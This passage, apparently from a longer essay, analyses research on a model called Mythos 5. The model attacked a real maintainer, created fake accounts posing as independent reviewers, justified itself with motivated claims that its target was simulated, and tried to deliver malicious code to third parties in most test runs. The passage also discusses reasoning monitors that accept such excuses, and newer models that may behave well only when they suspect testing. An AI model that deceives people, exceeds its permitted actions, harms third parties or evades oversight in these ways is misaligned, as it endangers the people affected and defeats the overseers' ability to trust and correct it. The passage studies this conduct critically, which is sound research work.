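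Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project included a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, and more than any other model, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The arguments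 all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue.

They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. The term fits the pattern, but the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the maintainer was in fact real, a bad argument that he was real reaches a true conclusion and may be harder to notice than a bad argument that he was simulated. A useful control would be a case in which the maintainer is simulated and treating him as real would benefit the model.

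### Which mental terms the evidence supports

The fake accounts come close to meeting the definition of deception. They falsely presented one AI agent as several people. Mythos 5 had created them, so it is hard to see how it could have mistaken them for independent reviewers. The accounts could help the model only if the maintainer believed they belonged to different people. That is good evidence that the model used them to make him believe this, at least in the thin sense in which a chess program moves a knight to create a fork.

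The published evidence doesn't show whether the maintainer believed the accounts were real people, so "tried to deceive" is safer than "deceived". The replays also changed the evidence about who the maintainer was but didn't change whether the accounts could influence him. The equivalent of the sceptical dog owner would be a maintainer who has already said that he ignores comments from new accounts, or one who approves every change without reading comments. If the model created fake accounts in those cases too, a learned routine would explain its behaviour better than an attempt to change anyone's mind.

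The model's statement that the maintainer was simulated doesn't excuse the attempt. Someone who tries to fool a reviewer they think is an AI is still trying to produce a false belief, if AI reviewers can have beliefs. The statement is more relevant to whether the model intended to harm a person.

The evidence on that is much weaker. Mythos 5 could say, when asked, that the attack would hurt someone real, but this doesn't show that it was making that judgement while it attacked. In many of the runs in which models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. The share of these runs that did mention it ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. A driver who knows that a street has a school on it can still speed down it without thinking about the children, which is reckless but different from deciding to endanger them.

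Calling the maintainer simulated also doesn't show that Mythos 5 lied to its evaluators. The definition of lying requires that the model didn't believe this claim, and bad reasoning can produce sincere beliefs. The model may also have accepted the claim without believing it, as a hiker may pack for rain without believing it will rain.

None of these judgements relies on a brain score, and a brain score could not have changed them, because it would have been the same whether the model was attacking or answering questions.

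### Would a more brain-like model be more honest?

Some researchers hope that similarity to the brain could make AI safer, whatever it shows about beliefs. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues argue that people are a promising model for safe AI because they cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without too much danger, grasp what others mean, and cooperate. The researchers attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and the way it learns. One approach they examine is training AI systems further on brain recordings.

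The best evidence for this hope comes from vision. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues put a simulation of the first visual area of the cortex at the front of image-recognition networks, which made the networks harder to fool with small changes to a picture. Resistance to trick images is a safety benefit, but it has little to do with whether a system tells the truth. The experiments that deliberately changed language models' correspondence with the brain, or steered the models with brain signals, tested grammar, reading comprehension and reasoning, but not honesty.

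A closer resemblance to people gives little reason to expect honesty, since people often deceive each other. Strategic deception depends on theory of mind, which people have to an unusual degree. Smith and colleagues note that researchers have seen sophisticated deception in primates and crows, which are also known for their social intelligence. A model that represented other minds more as people do might therefore be better at both cooperation and deception. People are also prone to motivated reasoning, and if Järviniemi and colleagues are right about Mythos 5, its resemblance to people was part of the problem.

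The kind of brain data also matters. Nothing in recordings of people following a story rewards a model for telling the truth.

A more modest argument is that human-like failures would be easier to foresee, because people have long experience of each other. This has some force when a model makes human-like mistakes, but the resemblance can also mislead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how fluent conversation leads people to treat a system as they would a friend or a trusted expert. People who hear that a model is "brain-like" may give it more of that trust than a brain score can justify.

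### Mental terms as a way to predict

We can still say that models want, believe or try to do things. Freire and colleagues distinguish "as-if" descriptions, which credit a system with goals or memory because it behaves accordingly, from the stronger claim that it has intentions or understanding as people do. Interpretationists would say that having a mind just means fitting an as-if description well enough. Even people who reject that view can find such descriptions very useful. For example, "the agent is trying to get the data" is shorter than a list of commands and helps them predict more.

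We can judge such a description by what it predicts. "Mythos 5 believes the maintainer is simulated" predicts that the model will stop when the evidence shows that the maintainer is real, but it did not stop. "Mythos 5 is trying to finish the task and gives little weight to who gets hurt" predicts that the model will carry on, and that when it does stop, the reason will more often be an obstacle than concern about harm.

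Järviniemi and colleagues' larger experiment fits the second description. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the permitted approaches had failed and the model could attack an unrelated third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. When it held back, its reasoning mostly pointed to a practical barrier. Opus 5, a model from the same company, tried in only 1% of runs, and it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. If the description is right, Mythos 5 should also attack more often where attacking is easier, as Järviniemi and colleagues predict.

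A description that predicts behaviour well doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, but it helps people look for that mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, much as Friedman and Duede do, that behaviour should guide this search, and recommend looking at odd cases and breakdowns. To explain why the same facts changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, a researcher could look inside the model for a state that represents the maintainer as real, and check whether it disappears during the attack or persists without affecting the model's actions.

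The choice of description also has practical consequences. People who describe the model as mistaken will try to give it better information, which made no difference in the replays, while people who describe it as biased towards finishing the task will check its excuses against the facts. An automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the statement that a target is simulated and raise no alarm. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

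Newer Anthropic models attacked far less in the 100 challenges, and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, a suspicion that appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. They may behave well because they care more about staying within bounds, or because they think someone is checking. Both explanations predict the same results in this experiment, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which is right. To find out, someone would have to test the models in a setting that they don't recognise as a test.
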